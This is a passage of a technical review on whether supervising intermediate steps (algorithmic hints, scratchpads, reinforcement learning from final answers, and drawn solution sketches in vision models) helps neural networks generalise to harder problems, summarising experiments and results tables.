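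The next table compares four ways of training the same type of network. The networks were trained on problems with at most 16 nodes and scored on problems with 64. The last column shows Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's improved network, which was trained without hints. It still reads out its intermediate state and feeds it back in, as a hint-trained network does, but there are no training targets for that state. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also removed information about input order from tasks whose answers do not depend on it.

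| Algorithm | No hints | Standard hints | Hint-ReLIC | Improved network, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 95.2 | 90.7 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
| Strongly connected components | 57.6 | 38.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| Articulation points | 82.0 | 88.9 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 95.0 | 93.4 | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| Floyd–Warshall shortest paths | 40.8 | 46.5 | 72.2 | 42.2 |

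Across all 18 algorithms, ordinary training without hints beat standard hints on 12, and the improved version of training without hints beat them on 14. But Hint-ReLIC, which does use hints, beat ordinary training without hints on 15 of the 17 algorithms that Bevilacqua and colleagues tested. Extra hints account for only part of this gain. On heapsort, they raised the standard score from 32 to 49 percent, and Hint-ReLIC's new training signal raised it to 95 percent.

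The information in the hints was therefore useful, and much of the earlier harm came from making the network predict each hint. But sorting did not need them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova reached 98.7 percent on it without hints by training the network to treat lists with the same relative order alike, such as (2, 1, 3) and (20, 5, 90). Both methods require someone to know which changes to a problem leave the procedure the same.

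#### Later work on hints

Results are also mixed for newer networks. *FloydNet* (2026) reports that hints improved results on six CLRS tasks, including depth-first search and finding the longest common subsequence, but not on most others. Predicting hints takes extra memory, so the networks with hints had 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the hints.

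*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) warns that accurate answers and supervised steps do not necessarily show that a network trained on hints follows the algorithm. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Mylonas and Spyropoulos found many intermediate states in the standard insertion-sort model that already contained the sorted list before the algorithm would have finished. That model had learned its hints only weakly.

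Fitting the hints more closely does not remove the problem. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* describes a network that matches every hint in training. On graphs outside its training range, however, it marks some nodes as reached before the search gets to them.

Researchers in this field still use supervised steps, however. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova returned to them in 2025 with a method that trains each step separately, starting from the correct discrete state. Another method, ForgetNet (2024), removes the network's record of earlier steps, which its designers argue harms generalisation. Both methods resemble the inductive scratchpad.

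### Correct steps that hide the hard one

Teacher forcing can cause a different problem by making later steps too easy to predict from earlier ones. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studies this with a task that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from one start node. The model receives the start node, the node at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the graph's links, and has to write out that arm from start to end.

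In one example, the graph has 12 arms, the start node is 29 and the target is 2. The correct answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Teacher forcing turns this answer into four separate predictions.

| Node to predict | Correct node just before it | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29 | Choose among 12 links by tracing the arm back from 2 |
| 6 | 12 | Look up the link from 12 |
| 59 | 6 | Look up the link from 6 |
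| 2 | 59 | Look up the link from 59, or copy the target |

Only the first choice requires search. To make it, the model has to trace the links back from 2 to 59, 6 and 12. Each of the other nodes needs one lookup, which the model learns quickly. Nearly all the training signal then goes into a skill that does not help with the first choice.

Suppose a model has learned the lookups but guesses the first node. With teacher forcing, it gets the first node right 1 time in 12 and the other three every time, so its accuracy per node is 77 percent. When it writes the whole path itself, a wrong first node takes it down the wrong arm, so it succeeds only about 8 percent of the time.

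This failure happens on new graphs of the same size as those in training, so it is more basic than a failure to generalise to longer problems. Frydenlund confirmed it even for graphs with nine nodes. The number of supervised steps is therefore a poor guide to how much a network can learn from them.

Several changes to the training made small versions of the task learnable:

| Change | What the model practises as a result |
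|---|---|
| Hide or replace some of the correct earlier nodes | Tracing several links when the node just before is missing |
| Predict the order of all the remaining nodes at each position | Finding the whole arm from the start |
| Name a random node on the arm as the target | Shorter searches as well as the full one |
| Mix arms of different lengths | Shorter searches as well as the full one |
| Train on certain branching trees | Smaller choices of the same kind along the way |

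If the model has to predict 6 while 12 is hidden, it must trace the arm back from 2 to 59 and 6, which is most of the work it needs to do for the first choice. Random targets and mixed lengths still help, even though they leave the easy lookup in place. Frydenlund therefore argues that the lookup causes only part of the failure, and that the model mainly lacks practice on smaller versions of the search. None of the changes worked well as the graphs grew, so this argument offers an explanation but not a full solution.

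The scratchpad experiments support the explanation. When the model first wrote the arm in reverse, as 2, 59, 6, 12, 29, it learned the task easily, because only one link leads into each of these nodes. A scratchpad that listed the first and last node of each arm in pairs worked in only 4 of 80 runs, because matching a pair means crossing a whole arm in one step. The forward path, the reversed path and the list of pairs are all correct, but only the reversed path divides the search into steps the model can learn. This agrees with Abbe and colleagues' account, in which one hard step is enough to make a scratchpad hard to learn.

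### Asking for the answer too early

An experiment in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) seems at first to be strong evidence against supervising steps. Chen trained a recurrent Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly and writes no intermediate text to decide whether a directed path connects two nodes. A mask lets information travel along only one link at each step. The network trained on paths of one to five links, using five to eight steps, and was tested on paths of up to 12 links.

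Chen compared a loss on the last step only with a loss that also covers every step along the way:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(ŷ_T, y) + (α/T) · [CE(ŷ₁, y) + … + CE(ŷ_T, y)].

Here ŷ_t is the network's answer after step t, T is the number of steps, and CE is the penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. Only the last answer counts when α = 0, and all answers count equally when α = 1.

The target y is the same in every term. It is the final answer, repeated at each step, and not the correct intermediate state. So this is not step supervision in the sense used here. For a path s → v₁ → v₂ → v₃ → r, the difference looks like this:

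| Step | Farthest node that information from s can have reached | Target in Chen's loss | A true intermediate state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v₁ | r is reachable | v₁ is reachable |
| 2 | v₂ | r is reachable | v₁ and v₂ are reachable |
| 3 | v₃ | r is reachable | v₁, v₂ and v₃ are reachable |
| 4 | r | r is reachable | All four are reachable |

At the first three steps, the network cannot determine the answer, but the loss still penalises it for uncertain predictions. It can reduce this penalty by basing its predictions on other features of the graph. Chen suggests it used the graph's density or the number of links at its start node. When only the last step counts towards the loss, this problem does not arise in training, because even the smallest number of steps is enough for the longest path.

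The table gives averages over five runs for the wider of the two networks that Chen mainly compares, which has vectors of 256 numbers.

| Loss | Training accuracy, averaged over steps | 12-link paths after one step | 10-link paths with enough steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only (α = 0) | 87.6% | 50.0% | 84% |
| Small weight on every step (α = 0.1) | 94.1% | 69.4% | 50% |
| Full weight on every step (α = 1) | 96.9% | 65.4% | 51% |

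After one step, no network can have traced a 12-link path, so a method that relied only on tracing would score 50 percent. The higher scores in that column come from guessing. The networks that guessed early had better training accuracy but did no better than chance on 10-link paths, even when they had enough steps to solve them. A small weight on the early answers was as harmful as a large one. In a narrower network, with vectors of 128 numbers, no version got past eight links, so the harm appeared only when the network had the capacity to go further.

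Chen's result is a reason not to train a network to output an answer before it could have calculated it, but it is not evidence that training on correct intermediate states does harm. Altabaa and colleagues also applied a loss at every pass, though only to values the network could have calculated by then, and their network generalised well. Their task and design differ from Chen's in other ways, so a direct test would keep Chen's network and replace the repeated answer with the set of nodes reached so far.

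## Can a model find useful steps from final answers alone?

A pretrained language model can learn useful steps from rewards for final answers alone, mainly because it can already write some of those steps before the rewards begin. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues note in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) that models such as DeepSeek-R1 developed detailed written reasoning from training that checked only their final answers. A network with random weights starts without this ability, and Abbe and colleagues proved that an unsupervised scratchpad does not help such a network on one version of the cycle task.

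### How rewards for answers select steps

GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, repeats four operations:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A checker gives each solution an outcome reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm calculates each solution's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.
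4. Training raises the probability of every token in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, with a limit on the size of each change.

If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage, so a mistaken step in a solution that reaches the right answer also becomes more probable. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

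A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will often be right. But if the steps it writes do not affect whether the guess is right, rewarding right answers does not favour any particular steps. This is roughly the situation of a randomly initialised network on the cycle task.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show that pretraining can affect whether a model finds useful steps from final answers alone. They trained Transformers from scratch on the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training solutions included the running parity, and the rest gave only the answer. After about 10 million examples, the models still scored around 50 percent when they always chose the most probable token, because they answered immediately and guessed.

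When the models chose tokens at random, however, they wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and got those answers right. The rest of the time they guessed, and half of their guesses were right, so their accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5 percent. Solutions with steps therefore made up 40 percent of the right answers. If a model repeatedly trains on only its right answers, the odds of writing the steps double each round, and the share of solutions with steps rises from 25 percent to 40, 57, 73 and 84 percent.

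In the experiments, reinforcement learning quickly raised accuracy to 100 percent, and the typical solution grew from 1 token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning works unless solutions with steps are exponentially rare in the pretraining data. When they switched from pretraining to reinforcement learning too early, some models wrote longer solutions without becoming accurate.

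The rewards in this experiment selected steps already demonstrated in the pretraining data, and the test strings were no longer than the training strings. The experiment shows how training on final answers can get started, but not whether the steps extend to harder problems.

### Easy problems make harder ones learnable

Ran-Milo and colleagues studied this question with two chains of linked nodes. The model receives a starting node and the links, in any order, and has to name the last node of the starting node's chain. It may write other nodes first, but the reward depends only on the last node it writes.

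The analysis assumes that pretraining has left the model slightly more likely to step forwards along a chain than backwards, and that the model sometimes jumps elsewhere. After a jump of more than one place, it is equally likely to finish at the end of either chain. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of such a jump at each step and otherwise moves forwards. If it starts two links from the end, it avoids a jump 64 percent of the time. From 20 links away, it does so about 1 percent of the time, so its answer is almost a coin toss and the reward contains little information about its steps.

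Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training can succeed in polynomial time if a fixed share of the problems start near the end of a chain. The model then steps forwards with high probability from every node, including nodes farther from the end than any starting point in training. If every problem starts far from the end, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training.

The analysed model's design makes this extension easier. It has one layer and chooses each next node based only on the question and the current node, much like an inductive scratchpad. In further experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed most of the simplifying assumptions and found the same pattern.

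They also trained language models to solve systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding only the final answer and its format. Each problem's difficulty level reflects how much reasoning it requires.

| Starting model | Difficulty in training | Difficulty in test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6% |
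| Model pretrained on worked solutions to easier problems | 20 only | 20 | 43.2% |
| Same | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.8% |
| Same | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.7% |

The Qwen model trained on difficulties 1 to 10 did far better at difficulty 15 than the one trained only at difficulty 15. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can produce steps that work on problems harder than those in training. However, Qwen's pretraining data almost certainly included many written solutions to other mathematics problems, and models trained only on very simple problems failed on hard ones.

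### Rewards and demonstrations when the rules change

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, the best-known comparison of rewards with demonstrations, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning (RL) against supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. From that starting point, they compared RL with further SFT, using equal amounts of computation.

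One task is a card game in which the model must combine four card values into a formula that equals 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explains the new rule. The other task is to follow directions through city streets. Training uses compass directions such as "north", and the test uses relative ones such as "left". Each task has a text version and an image version.

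Chu and colleagues also changed only the images, training on black cards and testing on red ones, or training on routes in New York and testing in cities around the world.

| Task | What changed | Start | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Values of face cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | Values of face cards | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | Names of directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
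| Navigation, images | Names of directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, images | Colour of cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, images | Cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while further fine-tuning lowered them all. Some of the scores are less impressive than they look. The navigation scores under new direction names are for single actions, and in the image version neither method completed more than 1 percent of whole routes. The test in new cities has only 18 routes, so 77.8 percent is 14 routes.

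More importantly, this was not a test of step supervision, because training on the card demonstrations is close to answer-only training. They list the cards and their values and then give a correct formula, without the trial calculations needed to find it. The models trained by reinforcement learning could also revise their answers after feedback from a checker. With the same computation, their performance under the new card rule improved by 6 percentage points when they had ten attempts but by only 0.5 points when they had one. In the navigation task, the reward scored each action, not just the final outcome.

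Reinforcement learning also required demonstrations first. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning on demonstrations in the text card game, every reinforcement learning run failed because the base model wrote long, rambling answers. Research listed by Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, suggests that reinforcement learning mostly restores out-of-distribution ability lost during fine-tuning, and that it could not do so when the fine-tuning had been too short or too long.

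#### Adding the missing steps

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment with worked reasoning. They also varied the face-card values during training to see whether models would then pay attention to the rule in the prompt. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Original rule | Face cards as 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
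|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Written steps | 96% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| Written steps, varied rules | 97% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

The table shows two reasons for failure. The answer-only model ignored the new rule, and it scored 68 percent when Lin and colleagues marked its answers by the old one. Varying the rules in training largely fixed this for face cards worth 5 or 7, where accuracy rose from zero to 64 and 72 percent. But the model still failed when face cards were worth more than 10, because it also had to calculate with unfamiliar numbers. Written steps solved most of that problem.

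Steps helped less consistently in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a small grid with one box and tested on a larger grid. It solved 64 percent of the larger puzzles after training on answers alone, 53 percent after training on steps, and 74 percent after training on steps with varied instructions.

Training on demonstrated steps can therefore match or beat reinforcement learning when the rules change. But Lin and colleagues took the demonstrations from a Qwen3-8B model they had trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, and kept only solutions with right answers. The fine-tuned models were therefore copying reasoning that rewards had already improved. Lin and colleagues also chose each model's best checkpoint by its average score on these tests, so all the scores are probably somewhat high.

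#### From mathematics to other subjects

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of data explains much of the remaining gap. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but it used less data than reinforcement learning, which used eight attempts per problem.

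Most of the gap disappeared when fine-tuning used the same number of correct solutions, about 39,000 in total. Adding 98,000 incorrect ones closed it, perhaps because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many good steps. The best mixture did better than reinforcement learning, but 90 percent of it came from the model already trained with rewards. Fine-tuning can therefore pass on what reinforcement learning has found, but this result doesn't show that the rewards were unnecessary.

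Too little training can also make demonstrations look worse than they are. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on long solutions to mathematics problems. On coding and science questions, accuracy often fell at first, then rose above its original level with further training. After eight passes through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 44 to 63 percent on graduate-level science questions. When trained on only the tidy final solutions, without the exploratory reasoning, it reached 48 percent.

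Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game also raised the science score to 53 percent. Ren and colleagues suggest that habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake carry over between subjects. Weaker models gained little. Training on long reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that handle images, filtering the fine-tuning data to narrow the gap in generalisation between SFT and RL.

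### Does it help to grade every step?

When only the final answer is rewarded, the training algorithm has to infer which steps deserve credit. Early studies of grading the steps had mixed results on how much this matters. On school mathematics problems, Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on the steps and feedback on the final answer led to similar final-answer accuracy, but that reliable reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* later gave clearer evidence in favour of grading the steps.

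In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether solutions' total scores contain enough information to recover each step's grade. Suppose three kinds of step, a, b and c, each earn an unknown number of points. If a solution with a and b scores 2, one with b and c scores 1, and one with a and c scores 1, then a and b must each earn one point and c none.

Their method estimates the points for each step by fitting the totals in this way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in a new model's estimated average score is at most of the order

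H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ)/n).

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored solutions and |R| is the number of candidate scoring rules. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a step in a given situation to how often the model that produced the data takes it. If C stays moderate, learning from totals needs at most polynomially more data than learning from graded steps.

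That condition is hard to meet for a language model that uses all its earlier text. The state at the last step then includes the whole solution so far, so C compares the probabilities of complete solutions and can grow exponentially with their length. The guarantee is more useful when a short state contains everything needed for the next step.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how many solutions are needed when each has one total score. For an error of ε, the number is of order H⁴/ε², where H is the number of steps, apart from coverage and logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the number of solutions needed by about 16. They prove that no method can do better in general.

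A learner can need far more solutions if a solution earns a reward only when every step is right. Ren and Xie prove that it may need on the order of 2^H solutions for a problem with H steps, even when the data cover every individual choice well. The task is like opening a combination lock without feedback on the separate digits. With 20 steps and two choices at each, only about one random attempt in a million succeeds. The easy problems in the chain experiment avoid this difficulty because they need few steps.

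A pretrained model can also learn to grade steps without examples of graded steps. In Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a model reads a solution, comments on it, marks each step and decides whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that last decision. After training on 3,200 solutions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution. On records of AI agents carrying out tasks, its accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent. This fits their analysis, in which the method works less well when the outcome doesn't depend mainly on whether the steps are correct.

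### Steps that the model never writes

Final answers give a much weaker signal when the steps are hidden vectors. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on school mathematics problems. Before answering, their latent models produce a series of vectors, each used as input for the next.

| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
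| Answers only, no intermediate steps | 18.7% |
| Latent steps, trained on answers only | 18.7% |
| Latent steps, also trained to predict the next written steps | 31.2% |
| Latent steps, also trained to reproduce the text of each step | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 43.1% |

The second row gives the best of several versions, none of which beat the model without steps. Most of the training signal from the answer reached only the first vector, and the later ones learned little. This agrees with the result for unsupervised scratchpads, even though GPT-2 was already pretrained. A likely reason is that pretraining gave it practice in continuing text but not in using its own hidden vectors as steps.

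The comparison is limited to a small, old model and does not test longer problems. It also differs from reinforcement learning on written solutions, because training does not compare the rewards of several solutions.

### Larger mazes from small ones

Some networks learn a repeatable procedure from answers alone, without pretraining. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on easy problems and tested them on harder ones. The tasks were mazes, chess puzzles and prefix sums (running totals of a string of bits, modulo 2).

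The maze network takes an image as input and applies the same small stack of layers repeatedly. Each pass combines information from neighbouring parts of the image, so information travels farther with every pass. The network can therefore run more passes on a larger maze without new weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that extra passes at test time helped the networks solve problems harder than any in training.

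However, running the network for too long can ruin a correct answer. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Arpit Bansal and colleagues (2022) called this "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it.

The first, *recall*, gives the network a copy of the maze on every pass, so the network doesn't have to preserve the maze in its hidden state, where repeated processing can damage it. Each new state then depends on the question (here, the maze) and the current state, as in an inductive scratchpad.

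The other change, *progressive loss*, discourages the network from learning a procedure that depends on the number of passes. During training, the network runs for a random number of passes, then continues from the result for another random number. Only the later passes contribute to the weight update. The network has to make progress from many partly finished states, so it can't rely on doing something special on, say, the seventh pass. With both changes, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes could solve 59 × 59 ones.

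The answers in these tasks contain more information than a yes-or-no label. For a maze, the target is an image that marks the whole route. For prefix sums, it is the parity after every bit, which is also what the parity scratchpad contains. Training gives the network a target for every part of the result but does not specify the order in which to work the parts out.

The network's design also partly makes up for the lack of demonstrations. A maze with a single route can be solved with a simple local rule, by closing off dead ends until only the route remains. A network that repeatedly applies the same operation to combine neighbouring cells is well suited to this rule. The Transformer in Abbe and colleagues' theorem has no such built-in advantage.

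Later researchers have applied the same approach to language models. Chen and colleagues cite several designs that reuse layers so that the model can compute more before answering, including one by Geiping and colleagues (2025). In text, though, the next relevant fact may be anywhere in the input, so extra passes help only if the network has also learned to find it.

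## Does drawing the steps help vision models generalise?

Drawing intermediate steps can help a vision model solve harder problems than those in its training data. In the main study of this question, though, it worked well only when the model drew one frame at a time, with each frame depending only on the one before. Models that drew the same steps all at once learned the training problems perfectly but did much worse on harder ones.

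### Early intermediate targets

A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that adds up the outputs of simple detectors. In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that if each detector sees only a limited number of pixels, a perceptron can't tell whether a drawn figure is all in one piece for images of every size.

Later networks had more layers, but some visual tasks still seemed too hard to learn without help. In *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016), each black-and-white image contains three small shapes like Tetris pieces, possibly rotated or enlarged. The network has to determine whether all three are the same shape. Most standard methods were wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

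Gülçehre and Bengio then built a network in two parts. They trained the lower part to identify the shape in each of 64 patches of the image, or to classify the patch as empty. The upper part uses these 64 results to compare the shapes. The table gives error rates on new images for this network and for one with the same structure trained only on the final answers.

| Training images | With intermediate targets | Final answers only |
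|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

Gülçehre and Bengio attribute the difficulty mainly to training getting stuck. However, in all three rows, the network without intermediate targets made no errors on its training images but did not work on new ones. The intermediate targets therefore also seem to have guided training towards a better rule.

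Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the task from final answers alone, using a much smaller network and newer training techniques such as batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser. A failure without intermediate targets may therefore reflect the network and training methods of the time. They then designed a harder task, in which the network must decide whether all the symbols in an image can be paired off by type. On a version with four types, a standard 34-layer vision network averaged 79 percent.

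#### Birds on new backgrounds

Both shape experiments tested models on new images of the same kind as the training images. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) also tested them on images from a different distribution. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of attributes chosen by people, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those attributes alone.

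The experiment used birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, each of the 200 species had its own type of background, so all the birds of one species might appear in front of a forest path. For testing, the backgrounds were shuffled. A standard model misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2 and 49.6 percent. On ordinary photographs, the standard model had been slightly better than the best bottleneck model, with error rates of 17.5 and 19.9 percent respectively.

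Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each attribute, so black wings, for example, appear in front of many backgrounds in training. The background is therefore a poor guide to wing colour, even though it identifies the species. They add that the benefit depends on the attributes and the kind of shift, and that they would not expect an arbitrary set of attributes to help.

Later work supports this caution. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) studied models whose concepts described the background as well as the bird. Retraining them on the bird concepts alone raised accuracy on the worst-affected groups of images by 6 to 13 percentage points. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) found that bottlenecks changed where models were sensitive to altered images but did not make them consistently more robust. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for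 Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that models can also predict the attributes wrongly under the new conditions, or have too few attributes to determine the answer.

A bottleneck has only one intermediate step, so these experiments can't show whether a model can extend a procedure to problems that need more steps.

### Tasks that require the whole picture

Lotfi and colleagues returned to Minsky and Papert's question using the cycle and maze tasks described earlier and two others, all of which need a chain of steps.

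In the *strings* task, the model has to classify images by whether they contain one long closed string or two shorter ones. The strings pass through invisible anchor points and cross each other many times. The curves join smoothly at these points, so no corners or dots mark the stages of the route.

The *pointer* task uses a grid with seven rows. A handwritten digit in the top left corner selects one of the other six rows, each of which contains small photographs of cars and planes. The model must predict whether the type of object at the left end of the selected row appears an even or odd number of times in that row. If the row shows a car, a plane, a car and a car, the answer is odd because there are three cars.

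A program draws a sketch of the solution for each image:

| Task | Finished sketch | What each new frame adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | The cycle through the rightmost node, in colour | Up to two nodes, one in each direction |
| Strings | The string through the rightmost anchor point, in colour | The string as far as the next anchor points |
| Mazes | The cells explored from the start, in colour | Cells up to 10 places farther away |
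| Pointer | The selected row, with the parity so far written on matching pictures | One more picture |

Starting from the rightmost node ensures there is only one correct sketch. In the pointer example, the row would end up marked 1, ×, 0, 1.

#### Globality in patches

The models are vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Lotfi and colleagues adapt the globality degree to patches. For a chosen threshold α, the degree is the smallest k for which some k patches satisfy

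I(X₁, …, X_k ; Y) ≥ α.

Here X₁, …, X_k are the contents of the chosen patches, Y is the label, and I is mutual information, as before. Lotfi and colleagues leave out the histogram used for text because large patches usually fit together in only one way, like jigsaw pieces, so a list of all the patches would already determine the image.

They expect the difficulty of learning to grow like n^k/α, where n is the number of patches and k is how many of them are needed to be informative enough. Their models use 196 patches, so n^k is 196 if one patch is enough and about 8 × 10²² if ten are needed. As with text, this is a conjecture.

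A task can have a low degree even when its answer depends on many patches. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this by changing the pointer task to ask whether the leftmost type of object makes up more than half of the row, instead of asking for parity. Both answers depend on every picture in the row, but a single picture provides a hint about the majority. A model with 86 million weights learned the majority version from labels alone, but neither it nor larger models learned the parity version without a sketch.

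#### Hiding parts of the image

To compare their tasks with ordinary image recognition, Lotfi and colleagues hid random patches of the images during both training and testing. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and cycle images with 12 nodes. In both cases they started from a model already trained on images from the internet, because a model starting from random weights could not learn the cycle task even when no patches were hidden.

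On ImageNet, the model still performed well when 90 percent of the patches were missing. A single patch can be strong evidence for the correct label, such as one that shows a cat's whiskers. On the cycle images, the model failed to learn once 30 percent of the patches were missing.

This fits the idea that the information in the cycle images is spread out. But hiding patches also leaves gaps in many of the links, so the model has to work out where those links lead before it can follow them. The comparison of parity and majority is cleaner because the two tasks use the same kind of image and differ only in the question.

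Pretraining on general images helped the model learn small cycle graphs, but the model still failed as the number of nodes grew.

### Three ways to draw a solution

In *single-frame CoS*, the model produces the finished sketch and the label in one pass. Training penalises both a wrong label and the squared difference between the predicted and correct pixels. The sketch is an extra training target for the same internal vectors that produce the label, and the model doesn't use it as an input when predicting the label.

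*Multi-frame CoS* works the same way but has a separate output layer for each intermediate frame. The model predicts all the frames in parallel, so it can't use one frame to work out the next.

*Inductive CoS* generates the frames in order. The network takes an image and returns the next frame, a label and a signal to stop or continue. If the signal is to continue, the new frame becomes the next input. The label from the last pass is the answer. As in the inductive scratchpad for text, the network has no access to older frames. This works because each frame contains everything needed for the next step, such as the walls of the maze and the cells coloured so far.

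When the model uses its own frames as input, small errors carry over from one step to the next. For example, a predicted pixel can be slightly too dark, and the next pass starts from that image. Training only on perfect frames does not prepare the model for inputs with these errors. Discrete text tokens mostly prevent small errors from carrying over.

Lotfi and colleagues therefore train on pairs of steps. The network receives a correct frame and predicts the next one, then receives its own prediction and predicts the frame after that. Training counts the errors in both predictions but treats the generated frame as a fixed input. Half of the network's inputs are correct frames and half are its own predictions.

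During training, the network must also predict the final label at every pass, including early passes when the coloured region is still small. This resembles the loss that harmed generalisation in Chen's experiment on paths in graphs. It seems to have done little harm here, perhaps because Lotfi and colleagues designed the images to have few superficial clues for early guesses. The network also had a correct next frame to learn from at each step, whereas Chen's had only the final answer, repeated at each step.

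### What the models learned

Each task had one million training images. Lotfi and colleagues trained models with about 22, 86, 307 and 632 million weights. Without a sketch, none of them did better than guessing on any of the main tasks.

With a single finished sketch, large enough models learned the pointer task, both kinds of maze and cycles with 24 nodes, but not strings with 20 anchor points. Inductive CoS models learned all of these tasks, including the strings, often at smaller sizes. On circular mazes, the smallest inductive model's accuracy was more than 30 percentage points higher than the smallest single-frame model's.

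Multi-frame CoS fell between the single-frame and inductive models. In one comparison across four sizes, the single-frame model learned the task only at the largest size, the multi-frame model at the three largest, and the inductive model at all four. Intermediate frames therefore made the training problems easier to learn, even when the model drew them in parallel.

#### Harder problems

Lotfi and colleagues made the mazes harder by moving the start and end cells farther apart. They kept the maze size fixed, so the extra steps required neither a larger image nor new positions. The two cells were 10 to 30 places apart in training and nearly as far apart as each maze allowed in the test. The training mazes also had a smaller region around the start, which kept the search short when there was no path.

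| Task | Training problems | Test problems | Single-frame CoS | Inductive CoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular mazes | Short distances | Long distances | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| Circular mazes | Short distances | Long distances | 63.0% | 96.9% |
| Pointer | 2 to 4 pictures per row | 5 pictures per row | 48.6% | 82.2% |
| Cycles | 12 nodes | 14 to 24 nodes | 64.8% | 88.2% |

Both methods scored at least 99.5 percent on new problems like those in training, so the single-frame models had learned their tasks, but they did not generalise to larger problems. On the strings task, the inductive model did better than the single-frame model at every larger size except the smallest, where the number of anchor points rose from 12 to 14.

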